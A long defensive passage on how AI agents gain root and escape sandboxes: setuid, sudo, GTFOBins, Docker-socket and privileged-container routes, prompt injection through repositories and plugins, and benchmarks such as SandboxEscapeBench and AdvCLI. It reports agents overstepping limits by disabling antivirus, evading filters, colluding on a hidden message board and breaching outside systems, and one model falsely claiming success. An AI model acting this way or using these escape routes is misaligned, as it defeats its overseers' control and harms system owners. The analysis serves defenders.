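Encryption hides the contents of captured traffic but not the addresses, the timing or the amount of data, as with a recording of a reverse shell. The name of a website visited over HTTPS is often visible too, either in the DNS lookup beforehand or in the opening message of the encrypted connection. Anyone who also has the session's keys can decrypt the recording, so a saved capture file remains sensitive.

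Linux divides root's powers into units called capabilities. A process needs the capability CAP_NET_RAW to create a packet socket. Linux man-pages' *capabilities(7)* lists promiscuous mode under another capability, CAP_NET_ADMIN, which also covers changes to firewall rules and routes. An agent running under an ordinary account usually has neither. But an administrator can attach capabilities to a program file, and the program then runs with them even when an ordinary user starts it. If a capture tool is set up this way, the agent can use it to record traffic without root access.

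A packet capture can run without sending any packets, so a network monitor may not detect it. A runtime monitor on the machine can record the system call that creates the packet socket, the process and user behind it, and any file the program writes, but not which packets someone later read. Packet sockets also have other uses, such as obtaining a network address automatically, so the command's arguments may help a defender more. Recording traffic on one port for ten seconds fits a debugging task better than saving all traffic overnight.

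### Debugging, inventory and authorised tests

When an application cannot reach its database, the type of failure helps locate the fault. A refused connection suggests that the database program has stopped, while no response suggests a firewall rule or a wrong address. An agent may reasonably try one port on the database server and, if the result is unclear, capture a few packets to check whether the request leaves the machine.

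Administrators also scan whole networks to find forgotten servers or services that should not be running. Nmap's reference guide lists network inventory among the tool's routine uses. Penetration testers, whom organisations hire to look for weaknesses, scan with the owner's permission, normally for an agreed range of addresses and period. A defender can compare an agent's targets with that range or with the user's request.

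A scan can go beyond the task even when it begins as troubleshooting. OpenAI's (2024) system card for its o1 models describes an early case from a security exercise in which the container the model was supposed to attack had failed to start. When the model could not connect, it treated the failure as a possible problem with name lookups and scanned the test network. The scan revealed that a misconfiguration had exposed the interface for managing the evaluation machine's containers.

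The limits of an authorised test also depend on its network settings. OpenAI later reported a problem in exercises run by Irregular, an outside evaluation company, which had notified it on 29 July 2026. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it to them. In one exercise, the fictional target's name matched a real domain, so a task meant to stay inside a simulation could lead the models to someone else's systems.

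### Limiting both with namespaces and capabilities

A network namespace gives a group of processes its own network devices, routing tables, firewall rules and port numbers, according to the Linux manual page *network_namespaces(7)*. The kernel also keeps separate connection tables for each namespace, so a process that lists connections finds only those in its own. A physical network device can belong to only one namespace at a time, so if the host keeps the device, a capture in the agent's namespace cannot record directly from it.

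A new network namespace has no link to the outside, so a scan there can reach only programs in the same namespace. Most agents need some network access, which usually comes through a veth pair, two connected virtual devices that pass packets from one namespace to another. *NETWORK_NAMESPACES(7)* (Linux Programmer's Manual, 2018) describes how such a pair can bridge to a physical device. A scan can then reach any destination that the routes and firewall rules permit. Those rules should be on the host's side of the link, where a process with CAP_NET_ADMIN in the agent's namespace cannot change them.

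Removing CAP_NET_RAW prevents capture through packet sockets and half-open scans that build their own packets, but ordinary connection attempts still work. The two measures therefore complement each other:

| Setting for the agent | What a scan can reach | What a capture can record |
|---|---|---|
| Own namespace with no outside link | Programs in the same namespace | Traffic within the namespace, if the agent has CAP_NET_RAW |
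| Own namespace with a veth link | Whatever the routes and firewall permit | Traffic on the namespace's own devices, if the agent has CAP_NET_RAW |
| Host's namespace, without CAP_NET_RAW | Whatever the host can reach, by ordinary connections | Nothing through a packet socket |
| Own namespace with a filtered link, without CAP_NET_RAW | Only permitted destinations, by ordinary connections | Nothing through a packet socket |

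Container software may grant CAP_NET_RAW by default, so an administrator should check the setting. A process that has dropped a capability can regain it by running a setuid-root program or a program file that carries the capability. The administrator can prevent this by removing the capability from the process's bounding set, which limits the capabilities the process can gain by running another program.

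To open a packet socket, a process must have CAP_NET_RAW in the user namespace that governs its network namespace. A user namespace has its own user IDs and capabilities, so a process can be root there without being root on the host. If a sandbox has its own user and network namespaces, root inside it may be able to capture the sandbox's traffic, but this does not let it capture on the host's interfaces.

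## Privilege escalation through setuid, sudo and container settings

A process that lacks root privileges, or a capability such as CAP_NET_RAW, can sometimes gain them by starting another program. Linux allows this because ordinary users need to do a few things that only root may do, such as changing their own passwords. Privilege escalation uses the same mechanism by exploiting a mistake in its settings or a flaw in the software behind it.

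### Three user IDs and the setuid bit

A Linux process has several user IDs, which are usually the same. According to the manual page *credentials(7)*, the real user ID determines who owns the process, and the kernel uses the effective user ID to decide what the process may do. For files, Linux checks a separate filesystem ID, which normally matches the effective one. The saved user ID is a copy of the effective ID from when the program started.

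The setuid bit makes a process's real and effective user IDs differ. Suppose a developer with user ID 1000 changes her password. Linux stores scrambled passwords in a file that only root can change, so the password-changing program belongs to root and has the setuid bit set.

1. The developer's shell makes a copy of itself, which inherits 1000 for all three IDs.
2. The copy calls execve to replace itself with the password program.
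3. The kernel finds the setuid bit on the program's file and sets the effective and saved IDs to the file owner's ID, 0. It leaves the real ID at 1000.
4. The program uses the real ID to work out who started it, and asks for that user's current password.
5. It writes the new entry. The kernel allows this because the effective ID is 0.
6. The program exits. The developer's shell has had ID 1000 throughout.

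A setuid program can also put its privilege aside and take it back later by switching the effective ID between the real and saved values:

| Moment | Real ID | Effective ID | Saved ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the developer's shell | 1000 | 1000 | 1000 |
| After the setuid program starts | 1000 | 0 | 0 |
| While it puts its privilege aside | 1000 | 1000 | 0 |
| After it takes the privilege back | 1000 | 0 | 0 |

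The process in the third row can return to root at any time, but a monitor that records only the effective ID would classify it as an ordinary process.

The password program is safe only if its code limits what the developer can do with root's rights. She still controls how the program starts, including its arguments and many of its settings, so setuid programs need extra precautions. For example, the Linux kernel documentation's *No New Privileges Flag* explains that the software that loads a program's shared libraries handles certain settings differently if the program is setuid. Otherwise, a user could make the program load her own code. Such precautions don't help if an administrator sets the setuid bit on a general-purpose program such as a text editor, because every user could then edit root's files.

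### What a sudo rule permits

The sudo program is itself setuid and belongs to root, but it follows a policy that the administrator writes, usually in a file called sudoers. According to the manual page *sudoers(5)*, a rule specifies who may run which command, on which machine and as which user. For example, a rule could let the user Anna restart the web server as root on the test machine. If several rules match, sudo applies the last one, even when an earlier one is more specific.

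By default, sudo asks for the user's own password, not root's. It then records the successful check and does not ask again for five minutes. Debian's *SUDOERS(5)* and Ubuntu's manual give 15 minutes.

The record normally applies only to the terminal and session in which the user typed the password. If a developer uses sudo and then starts an agent in the same terminal, the agent may be able to use sudo without a password until the record expires. But if the harness runs each command in a new session without a terminal, sudo ties the record to the parent process instead, and the developer's earlier password normally does not count. An administrator can prevent this reuse by setting the expiry period to zero, so that sudo requires a password every time.

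An agent usually cannot answer a password prompt, so administrators sometimes write a passwordless sudo rule for its account. A rule that only allows the agent to restart one service adds little risk. If a rule covers all commands, a successful prompt injection can make the agent run commands as root with no further check by sudo.

By default, sudo logs both allowed and refused attempts to run commands. If a user not listed in the sudo policy tries to run one, sudo also emails the administrator.

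### Why one permitted program can amount to full root

A program that sudo starts as root can start other programs. Many text editors and pagers can open a shell, which then also runs as root. By default, sudo logs the permitted editor command but not the commands run in that shell.

GTFOBins is a public catalogue of Unix programs that people can use to bypass local security restrictions on misconfigured systems. These are ordinary programs that mostly work as their developers intended, so an entry does not imply a bug. Systems become vulnerable when an administrator grants extra rights to a program that can do more than the administrator meant to allow. Penetration testers commonly search the catalogue, according to *LLMs as Hackers* (2023), and defenders can check their own sudo rules against it. *CARE* (2026), a paper on verifying agents' shell commands before they run, also cites it.

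In *Getting pwn'd by AI* (2023), researchers connected GPT-3.5 to a deliberately vulnerable Linux machine and told it to become root. It usually listed its sudo permissions and then used a permitted shell or a program listed in GTFOBins. It also searched for setuid programs but did not exploit the ones it found.

Which program gets elevated rights can matter more than how it gets them. *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026) describes ten kinds of training environment for agents that look for privilege escalation. Three of them give a program from GTFOBins a setuid bit, a passwordless sudo rule or file capabilities. An administrator who removes a risky sudo rule should therefore check whether the same program also has a setuid bit or file capabilities.

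Restricting a flexible program is difficult. The sudo manual warns against a rule that permits everything except a few named programs, since the same program can exist under another name. Wildcards also cause trouble. In the manual's example, a rule meant to let operators read log files also lets them read the password file, because the wildcard matches spaces and so permits a second file name. Three features of sudo help, each within limits:

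- *Noexec* stops a permitted program from starting others. The program can still change or overwrite files as root.
- *Intercept* checks each further program against the sudo rules and logs it. It does not cover commands that a shell carries out itself, and some programs do not work properly with it.
- *Sudoedit* makes a temporary copy of a file, runs the editor on the copy with the user's own rights and then updates the original. It suits an agent that needs to change one configuration file, provided that the file's contents cannot themselves grant root.

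Rules about setuid and sudo cover only part of privilege escalation. *Enhancing Linux Privilege Escalation Attack Capabilities of Local LLM Agents* (2026) uses 12 test cases, and only three involve misconfigured setuid programs or sudo rules. Three depend on weak or reused passwords, and three on information left in configuration files or the shell's history. Two use scheduled jobs, and one uses membership in the group that controls Docker, a program for running containers. The researchers who built the test set chose this mix, so it does not measure how common each problem is on real machines.

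### Authorised use, lasting changes and exploited flaws

An alert labelled "privilege escalation" may refer to very different events. If an agent restarts a web server under a sudo rule written for that purpose, the process gains root's rights, as the administrator intended. The sudo log records the account and the command, but not whether the user asked for the restart.

A new setuid bit or a change to the sudoers file has a more lasting effect. Making such a change to root's files already requires root's rights or control over those files, but the change lets other processes gain root later, even after the session has ended and the administrator has withdrawn the agent's original permission.

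Ordinary software installation can produce the same records. Some packages contain setuid programs, and a package manager can add sudo rules to a directory that the main policy includes. A defender can compare the changed file with the package manager's records. A setuid program runs with its owner's rights, so if an agent sets the setuid bit on a program that belongs to the developer, other users who run it gain the developer's rights, not root's.

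A process can exploit a flaw, such as a bug in a setuid program or the kernel, to gain rights that no rule gave it, and the sudo log may contain no record of this. One useful sign is a process that runs as root although its parent ran under an ordinary account, with no permitted setuid program to explain the difference. A kernel exploit may instead change the IDs of a process that is already running, and then no execve event records the change.

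Unwanted but authorised use calls for a narrower rule, a lasting change has to be found and reversed, and a flaw needs a software update. One command can belong to more than one of these groups. For example, an agent that uses a permitted editor to add a sudo rule has made authorised use of sudo and has also created a new route to root. An alert that records only the use of sudo would omit the new rule, which remains after the command ends.

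### How container settings can give root on the host

Some container settings let a process control the host without using sudo on it. Root in a container has user ID 0 on the host unless a user namespace maps it to another ID. Without that mapping, the container's restrictions stop its root user from acting as root on the host, and each of the following settings removes some of those restrictions.

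Docker's daemon, the background service that creates containers, normally runs as root and takes requests through a socket that appears as a file on the host. Developers sometimes make this socket available inside an agent's container so that the agent can build or start other containers. The agent can then also request a container that has root inside it and the host's whole file system attached, which gives it root access to the host's files. The agent's own user ID does not change, and sudo logs nothing. The new container's processes descend from Docker's software, so tracing their parent processes does not lead back to the agent. An ordinary account on the host has the same access if it belongs to the Docker group.

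*A privileged container* has every capability and access to the host's devices. People use one to run Docker inside a container or to work with special hardware. Root in such a container can mount the host's disk and read or change its contents.

A writable host mount lets a container change files in a directory on the host, usually so that an agent can edit a project. If the directory holds the host's system configuration, root in the container can change files that the host's services read. When a service running as root acts on a changed file, it carries out the agent's instructions with root privileges on the host. A mount limited to the project directory does not give this access directly.

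Privilege escalation through setuid, sudo or containers relies on risky settings rather than software flaws, so updating the kernel does not prevent it. People tend to add these settings when they want an agent to do more. If an agent cannot start a test database, for example, a developer may share the Docker socket with it, perhaps without realising that this amounts to giving it root.

### SandboxEscapeBench

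*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain et al., first version March 2026) tested whether models can find and use such weaknesses. Its benchmark, SandboxEscapeBench, comes from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body.

Each of its 18 tasks puts an agent in a container with a shell and, in most cases, root. The container runs inside a virtual machine, which acts as the host and keeps the agent away from real systems if it escapes. To succeed, the agent has to read a short text from a file on that host. The agent knows that the goal is to escape, but not which weakness the researchers have planted.

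The tasks cover three layers. Four concern orchestration, the software that manages containers across machines. Eight concern the settings and programs that run a container, including the three settings described above, and six concern the host's kernel. A security expert rated each task's difficulty from 1 to 5, and two others rated them independently with broadly similar results. The three settings all have the lowest rating, meaning a professional familiar with container escapes would need less than ten minutes for each.

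The researchers first ran nine models, normally five times per task, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the units of text a model reads and produces) per attempt. They later ran newer models with a limit of 100 million. The overall success rates in the table come from the paper's text for the first group, and are calculated from the number of failures in 90 attempts for the newer models.

| Model | Token limit per attempt | Successful attempts |
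|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.5 million | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5 million | 49% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.5 million | 27% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.5 million | 18% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.5 million | 16% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | 84% |
| GPT-5.4-Pro | 100 million | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | 64% |

The two groups are not directly comparable, because the newer models were allowed forty times as many tokens and success generally rose with the limit. The paper gives two figures for Claude Opus 4.5, 49 per cent in its main results and 56 per cent in the later comparison, and does not explain the difference.

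In the first group, the large models had little difficulty escaping in the easiest tasks. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each succeeded in 40 per cent of attempts at level 3, but neither solved any of the five tasks at levels 4 and 5, three of which concern orchestration and two the kernel. Marchand and colleagues report some success on kernel tasks below the hardest levels, so Help Net Security's *Breaking out* was too broad in reporting that kernel-level exploits went unsolved.

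Claude Mythos Preview solved every task in the public set at least once in five attempts, so the statement in AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes* that no model solved the hardest scenarios is out of date. AISI keeps a private set for its own tests.

A low score did not always mean that a model lacked the skill. GPT-5.2 stopped before using up its tokens in 92 per cent of its failed attempts, and refusals appeared in about 46 per cent of all its attempts. DeepSeek-R1 falsely claimed success in about 87 per cent of its failures. Defenders should therefore look for evidence on the host when an agent's log says it has escaped.

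In many of the newer models' failures, the sandbox stopped responding after the agent damaged it during its attempt. This happened in all 14 of Claude Mythos Preview's failures and in 20 of Claude Opus 4.6's 31. Marchand and colleagues count these crashes as failures because a crash in real use would attract attention and end the agent's access. An unexplained crash of an agent's container is therefore a reason to check the commands that came before it, although ordinary software faults also crash containers.

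Models also found four routes that the researchers had not planned. Two used default login details that the virtual machine's software had left in place. The researchers closed the gaps, but even professional sandbox designers can overlook settings.

The benchmark measures an agent's ability to escape a container under favourable conditions. The researchers planted a known weakness in every task, told the agent to escape and ran no monitoring that might have stopped it. The results therefore do not show how likely an agent is to escape from a well-configured container during ordinary work, and they provide little evidence about whether it would try. They are good evidence, however, that an organisation should not count on an agent failing to notice an exposed Docker socket.

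### What no_new_privs, fewer capabilities and a non-root account cover

The no_new_privs flag stops execve from giving a program more rights than its parent. After a process sets the flag, the setuid bit no longer changes user IDs and file capabilities add nothing, so sudo cannot give the agent root. Child processes inherit the flag, and a process cannot clear it once set. A defender can check the flag in each process's kernel-provided status file, according to Linux man-pages' *PR SET NO NEW PRIVS* (2026).

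With the flag set, the agent can no longer use sudo to install missing software. An administrator can install the usual packages beforehand or approve a separate installation process. The flag does not remove existing privileges, so a process that is already root remains root. According to the Linux kernel documentation, a process with sufficient privilege can still change its user ID without calling execve.

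The flag applies only to the agent's processes and their descendants. It does not stop the agent from gaining privileges if it can get a process outside that group to act for it, such as the Docker daemon, a scheduled job that root runs, or an SSH server that accepts a password the agent has found.

Removing a container's capabilities would block the planned escape routes in four SandboxEscapeBench tasks. Three of them depend on giving the container one dangerous capability, and the fourth uses a kernel flaw that the agent can reach only with CAP_NET_RAW. But a process with user ID 0 and no capabilities still counts as the owner of root's files, so it may be able to change them through a writable mount.

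Running the agent under an ordinary account closes many of these routes because normal file permissions apply. The agent can still use setuid programs, sudo and any group memberships the account has, so the restrictions work better together, as the table indicates.

| Route to root | no_new_privs | Capabilities removed | Ordinary account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setuid program or sudo | Blocks it | Limits what the new process can do | Does not block it |
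| Docker socket | Does not block it | Does not block it | Blocks it if the account has no access to the socket |
| Writable system files on the host | Does not block it | Does not block a process with user ID 0 | Blocks it if file permissions prevent changes |
| Dangerous capability in a container | Does not block it | Blocks it | Usually blocks it, unless a setuid program restores the capability |
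| Kernel flaw | Does not block it in general | Blocks flaws that require a removed capability | Blocks flaws that require root at the start |

One kernel task in SandboxEscapeBench uses a flaw that lets an ordinary user become root, so the shared kernel remains a weak point even with all three restrictions in place. Updates fix known flaws of this kind. For unknown flaws, Marchand and colleagues cite advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that, like NVIDIA's, favours a virtual machine, with a container inside it to remove unnecessary privileges.

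## Why an agent issues such commands: user requests, planted instructions and its own initiative

SandboxEscapeBench tests whether a model can escape from a container when researchers tell it to. When an agent attempts an escape on a machine in real use, a defender also has to ask why. The user may have requested the escape attempt, someone else may have planted the instruction in a file the agent read, or the agent may have decided to try it while working on something else.

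When an agent searches a server for programs with the setuid bit, the process log can look identical whether the search came from the user, a planted instruction or the agent itself. If the user asked for a security check, the defender needs to know whether that user had permission to order one. If the instruction came from a downloaded project, an outsider is using the agent and the user's rights, probably without the user's knowledge. If nobody asked, the agent may have hit a permission error and started looking for a way around it.

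### Harmful requests from the user

*Your Harness is Not Secure* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often agents carry out harmful requests. Its benchmark, AdvCLI, has 140 tasks. The imagined attacker is an employee who cannot run shell commands directly and can only instruct an agent in ordinary language. The paper's current results include models from 2026.

The test network consists of three Linux containers: a workstation where the agent runs, an administration server and a web server. All data and passwords are synthetic, and the researchers reset the network after each task. Forty tasks state only a harmful goal, such as deleting an important system directory. In 74 others, the task also names a technique from ATT&CK and outlines how to apply it. The remaining 26 have several stages, in which the agent must first gain higher privileges and then move to another machine.

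Luo and colleagues report an attempt rate, which they call bypass success, and a success rate. The attempt rate counts every run in which the agent uses a tool in the sandbox after receiving the request, even if it only looks at one file and then refuses. The success rate counts only runs in which the harmful effect occurred. Programmed checks confirm the effect, for example by testing whether a file has disappeared.

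Luo and colleagues tested 14 combinations of agent and model. When a request named a technique, the agents attempted 72 per cent of tasks on average and succeeded in 46 per cent. When it gave only a goal, they attempted 44 per cent and succeeded in 24 per cent. For chains, the figures were 40 and 19 per cent. The researchers suggest that a named technique gives the agent steps to follow, many of which resemble normal administration. The comparison is inexact because some goals have several technique versions and so count more than once.

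The paper also gives success rates by ATT&CK tactic for eight of the combinations. The table shows the two tactics closest to privilege escalation and remote shells. Command and Control is ATT&CK's name for communicating with machines an attacker has taken over. The columns marked "as a contest" give results when the researchers added a sentence presenting the task as a capture-the-flag test, a kind of hacking exercise.

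| Agent and model | Privilege escalation | As a contest | Command and control | As a contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, GPT-4o | 53% | 84% | 38% | 50% |
| ReAct, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53% | 47% | 19% | 44% |
| ReAct, Kimi K2.6 | 37% | 42% | 38% | 50% |
| OpenClaw, GPT-4o | 42% | 42% | 19% | 13% |
| OpenClaw, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 58% | 68% | 44% | 44% |
| OpenClaw, Kimi K2.6 | 53% | 74% | 44% | 56% |
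| OpenAI Agent SDK, GPT-5.4 | 11% | 16% | 31% | 44% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.7 | 11% | 47% | 31% | 31% |
| Average | 39% | 53% | 33% | 41% |

ReAct is a simple agent design in which a model alternates between reasoning and acting, OpenClaw is an open-source agent that operates a computer, and the OpenAI Agent SDK is a toolkit for building agents. The percentages are consistent with totals of 19 privilege-escalation tasks and 16 command-and-control tasks, so one task would change a result by five or six percentage points.

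On average, the agents succeeded less often at command and control. Luo and colleagues think these tasks may trigger refusals because they involve explicit outside communication, or may fail because they take more steps. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 were exceptions, each succeeding at five command-and-control tasks but only two privilege-escalation tasks.

The added sentence had its largest effect on Claude Code, whose successful privilege escalations rose from two to nine. The sentence gave the model no evidence of permission, so a refusal that depends on the stated purpose offers little protection against a user who lies about it.

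Repeating the requests also raised the success rate. In eight combinations that the researchers ran five times, the agents completed 70 per cent of the technique tasks at least once, compared with 46 per cent in a single attempt. When the researchers screened the technique requests before they reached the agent, Meta's Llama Guard 4 let through about 29 per cent and OpenAI's Moderation API 84 per cent. The paper's text describes Llama Guard as failing to block most of these requests, which does not match the paper's own figure.

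The benchmark labels every request malicious, but some could come from an honest administrator. One asks the agent to make the system more robust by testing privilege escalation through a setuid program. In a published transcript of another task, Cursor's command-line agent checked its sudo rights, found it needed no password and became root with its next command. The passwordless sudo rule contributed as much to that result as the agent did. The system prompt for some of the agents told them to finish the work without asking questions, an option agents normally have in real use.

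### Requests for information about a machine or network

AdvCLI has no group of tasks for reconnaissance or discovery, the tactics that include port scans. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) covered both in *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants*. They gave 205 test requests in 13 categories to OpenClaw and five products based on it. The table shows how many requests each agent carried out in three of these categories.

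| Agent | Reconnaissance, of 14 | Discovery, of 29 | Privilege escalation, of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 mini | 10 | 16 | 2 |
| KimiClaw | 14 | 20 | 3 |
| ArkClaw | 7 | 22 | 1 |
| QClaw | 14 | 24 | 5 |
| AutoClaw | 13 | 22 | 7 |
| MaxClaw | 7 | 14 | 1 |

AutoClaw, a desktop version from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, carried out 13 of the 14 reconnaissance requests and 70 per cent of those for privilege escalation. The paper's examples make these figures less alarming. For reconnaissance, AutoClaw displayed the machine's network settings and current connections without scanning anything, as a developer might do when a program cannot get online. For privilege escalation, it listed its own privileges and some program directories. This could help an attacker plan, but the agent gained no new rights, so the 70 per cent is not a rate of successful escalation.

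Other successes were more serious. OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 mini used a setuid program to become root, and KimiClaw scanned the local network for other machines. The categories mix such actions with routine diagnostics, so a single success rate does not distinguish between them.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that many of the commands are dual-use, but argue that the agents are too eager to complete a task and fail to recognise a command as the first stage of an attack. However, an agent that refused to show network settings could do little to fix a network. A fairer test would pair each harmful request with a harmless one that needs the same command and measure whether the agent treats the two differently.

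The software around the model also affected the results. OpenClaw with the model Kimi K2.5 carried out one of 12 requests for lateral movement, while KimiClaw, which uses the same model, carried out eight. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to KimiClaw's tools and its handling of long tasks, although the two may also have run in different environments. In the paper's breakdown by stage, the figure of 24 per cent for AutoClaw's tool use leaves out the 29 discovery requests. Including them raises it to 42 per cent.

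### From a repository, package or plugin to a command

With planted instructions, the person who wants the command is someone other than the user. In a code repository, the path usually has four steps:

1. An attacker puts text where an agent is likely to read it, such as a project's documentation, a code comment or a log file.
2. A user gives the agent an ordinary task, such as reviewing the project, and the agent opens the file.
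3. The model treats the planted text as part of the task and changes its plan.
4. The model issues a tool call that fits the new plan.

Wang and colleagues report that comments in a file under review redirected KimiClaw's plan. They also report that an attacker could get the agent to open a reverse shell. In July 2026, researchers at the AI Now Institute showed that text in an outside code library could lead Claude Code and Codex to run an attacker's program during a security review, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*.

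The tool call at the last step may look harmless, because project documentation often tells developers to run a setup script, and an agent following genuine documentation runs the same kind of command. To find the cause, an investigator has to check both what the agent read before the call and what the script ran after it.

An attacker can use a software package to carry out an attack without persuading the model of anything. Many package managers run a script from the package during installation, so the attacker's code starts as soon as the agent installs the package. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, ArkClaw chose to install a malicious package from npm, the main public collection of JavaScript libraries, but had no say in the commands inside it. A developer who installed the same package by hand would have had the same problem.

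Plugins add tools or instructions to the agent, so a malicious plugin can affect every later task. Agents with long-term memory have a similar weakness, because text that an attacker plants in the memory may influence the agent weeks later. By then, the document the text came from may be gone from the machine, and the user's latest request will be unrelated to the planted text.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have confirmed parts of this problem by releasing mitigations for flaws in their coding agents. eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* describes the flaws, which researchers presented in August 2026. A prompt injection in Claude Code could lead to code execution and stolen credentials, and an attacker could bypass Gemini CLI's restrictions on which commands the agent may run. Organisations with similar default settings may still be at risk.

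These are mostly demonstrations, and they provide no estimate of how often such attacks succeed in practice. OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Claude Code Exploited via Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, blurs the difference between a demonstration and an actual attack. It covers a demonstration by researchers at Mozilla's 0DIN that hidden prompts in an apparently clean repository could give an attacker remote access to a developer's machine. The entry, whose summary is AI-generated, refers to direct harm to developers but describes only potential access.

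Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, sees the main danger in a common design where one process handles untrusted data, runs commands and has access to sensitive systems. On this view, an organisation can reduce the risk by separating these functions across processes, even if models can't recognise every planted instruction.

### Irregular's simulated company

An agent may also issue such a command when neither the user nor an outsider has asked for it. Irregular's *Emergent Cyber Behavior* (March 2026) describes experiments in a fictional company called MegaCorp. Irregular built a real network with servers and applications and gave AI agents routine office jobs. The system prompts, the standing instructions that an agent receives before any request, urged the agents to succeed but did not mention hacking or security.

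In the first scenario, a lead agent assigned research to an analyst agent that could run shell commands and had an ordinary login for the company wiki. A user asked for a fact that appeared only in a restricted document. The wiki denied the analyst access, and the analyst told the lead. But the lead's prompt included the line "Do not take no for an answer!" and told it to have its analysts work creatively around obstacles. The lead claimed there was an emergency and that the board was furious, neither of which the user had mentioned, and ordered the analyst to exploit vulnerabilities. The analyst studied the wiki's source code, found a weakness, gained administrator access and retrieved the document.

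The second scenario involved privilege escalation on a Windows backup server. An attacker with access to the company's chat asked an agent to download a file that was malware, and the server's antivirus program blocked the download. The agent's prompt described downloads as urgent and included an instruction not to accept errors. In one run, the agent tried to turn off the antivirus program but lacked the rights to do so. It then searched its own tool directory, found an administrator's password in an unrelated script, used it to disable the antivirus program and completed the download.

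In the third scenario, a malicious user asked two agents to publish a social media post that included a password, and a filter blocked the post. In some runs, the agents disguised the password until the filter let the post through.

In the second and third scenarios, a malicious user supplied the harmful goal, but the agents chose on their own to get around the safeguards. A defender who looked only for planted instructions would not find one to disable the antivirus program, because nobody had given that instruction.

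Irregular names four contributing factors:

- freedom to run almost any command
- prompts that encourage initiative
- obstacles or hints in the environment, such as an "access denied" message
- conversations in which two agents keep pushing each other to continue

The transcripts make each factor plausible, but the report does not compare the same tasks with and without each factor. It also omits the number of runs. Irregular says the backup agent was highly likely to refuse after the antivirus warning, and the agents in the third scenario refused in most runs. The experiments are good evidence that such behaviour can occur but do not measure how common it is.

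Irregular also argues that MegaCorp did everything right by conventional standards. This is hard to accept for the backup server, because someone had left an administrator's password there in a file the agent could read, and Irregular itself calls this a common bad practice. Removing the password would have closed the route the agent used, whatever its prompt said.

Irregular cites a case from real use in February 2026, when a coding agent was trying to stop a web server and an authentication barrier blocked it. The agent found another way to get root privileges instead of reporting the problem. Irregular's source is a Reddit post, so the case is weaker evidence than the transcripts, but it resembles an ordinary maintenance job more closely than the MegaCorp scenarios do.

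### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

The best-known case outside a simulation involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), several OpenAI models were taking part in internal cybersecurity evaluations with reduced safeguards. They communicated through unauthorised channels, exploited weaknesses in shared infrastructure, gained internet access and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems. An internal research model, similar in scale to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, was mainly responsible.

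OpenAI asked two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the events of 7 to 13 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says that their 91-page report focuses on how the agents worked together through a secret message board. METR reported that about 1,200 agents, which should have had no contact with one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 of them joined the attack. A defender who read only one agent's log would have missed much of why it acted as it did, because other agents were supplying information and suggestions.

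CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, a news article on the company's technical report, dates the behaviour's appearance to May, more than two months before the breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting flaws and leaving their test environments. The agents also accessed other outside organisations' systems.

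In a separate set of 122 test runs, AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions on the internet. All of them occurred in 10 runs, or about 8 per cent of the total. One episode can include several actions, so dividing 19 by 122 would overstate the share of runs affected. The 8 per cent figure applies only to the tasks and permissions in those tests.

### Rival explanations for an agent's own initiative

The agents behind the intrusion may simply have been pursuing their task. Fortune (2026) reported in July that OpenAI's models had searched Hugging Face's datasets for answers to ExploitGym, the benchmark they were trying to pass. OpenAI described them as acting "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem". Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, said that the agent had been mapping what it could do and had behaved fairly cautiously. METR later judged that the agents were trying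 more to understand how the evaluation's scoring program worked than to steal the answers.

OpenAI also says that the actions were misaligned with the goals of the assigned tasks. The two statements are compatible if the agents were trying to get a good result in a way that the task did not permit. In a cybersecurity evaluation, the agent is already told to attack a permitted target, so an attack on the wrong machine is weaker evidence about what the same model would do while editing a website.

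Prompts that urge persistence are a plausible cause of the agents' behaviour in Irregular's experiments. The backup agent mentioned the urgency of its task just before it tried to disable the antivirus program. But a model's stated reason does not prove what caused its behaviour, and many runs with the same prompt ended in refusal. Such prompts are also common in commercial agents because they help the agents finish legitimate work.

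Training could produce the same behaviour without any urging if it rewards results and does not penalise forbidden methods. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI concluded the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* lists changes to pretraining and reinforcement learning among its planned actions. This suggests that OpenAI considers training part of the problem, but it doesn't show how much the earlier training contributed. ROME's developers also suspected reinforcement learning, and they too lacked a comparison that would settle the question. Behaviour that recurs for two months could come from a habit learned in training or from a security weakness that stayed open all that time.

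Sometimes the limits of the task may be wrong or unclear. In the misconfigured exercises that Irregular ran for OpenAI, for example, an agent could reach a stranger's system without breaking through any barrier. This does not explain the Hugging Face incident, because OpenAI says its models bypassed controls meant to keep them off the internet. The reduced safeguards may have made that incident harder to stop. According to the technical report, the guardrails in OpenAI's public products would have detected the activity as unsafe, although this is OpenAI's own assessment after the event.

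Several of these causes can operate together. Researchers could separate them by repeating a test with one condition changed:

| Explanation | Condition to change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Pursuit of the task | Give the agent a permitted way to finish | The agent uses it and leaves the safeguards alone |
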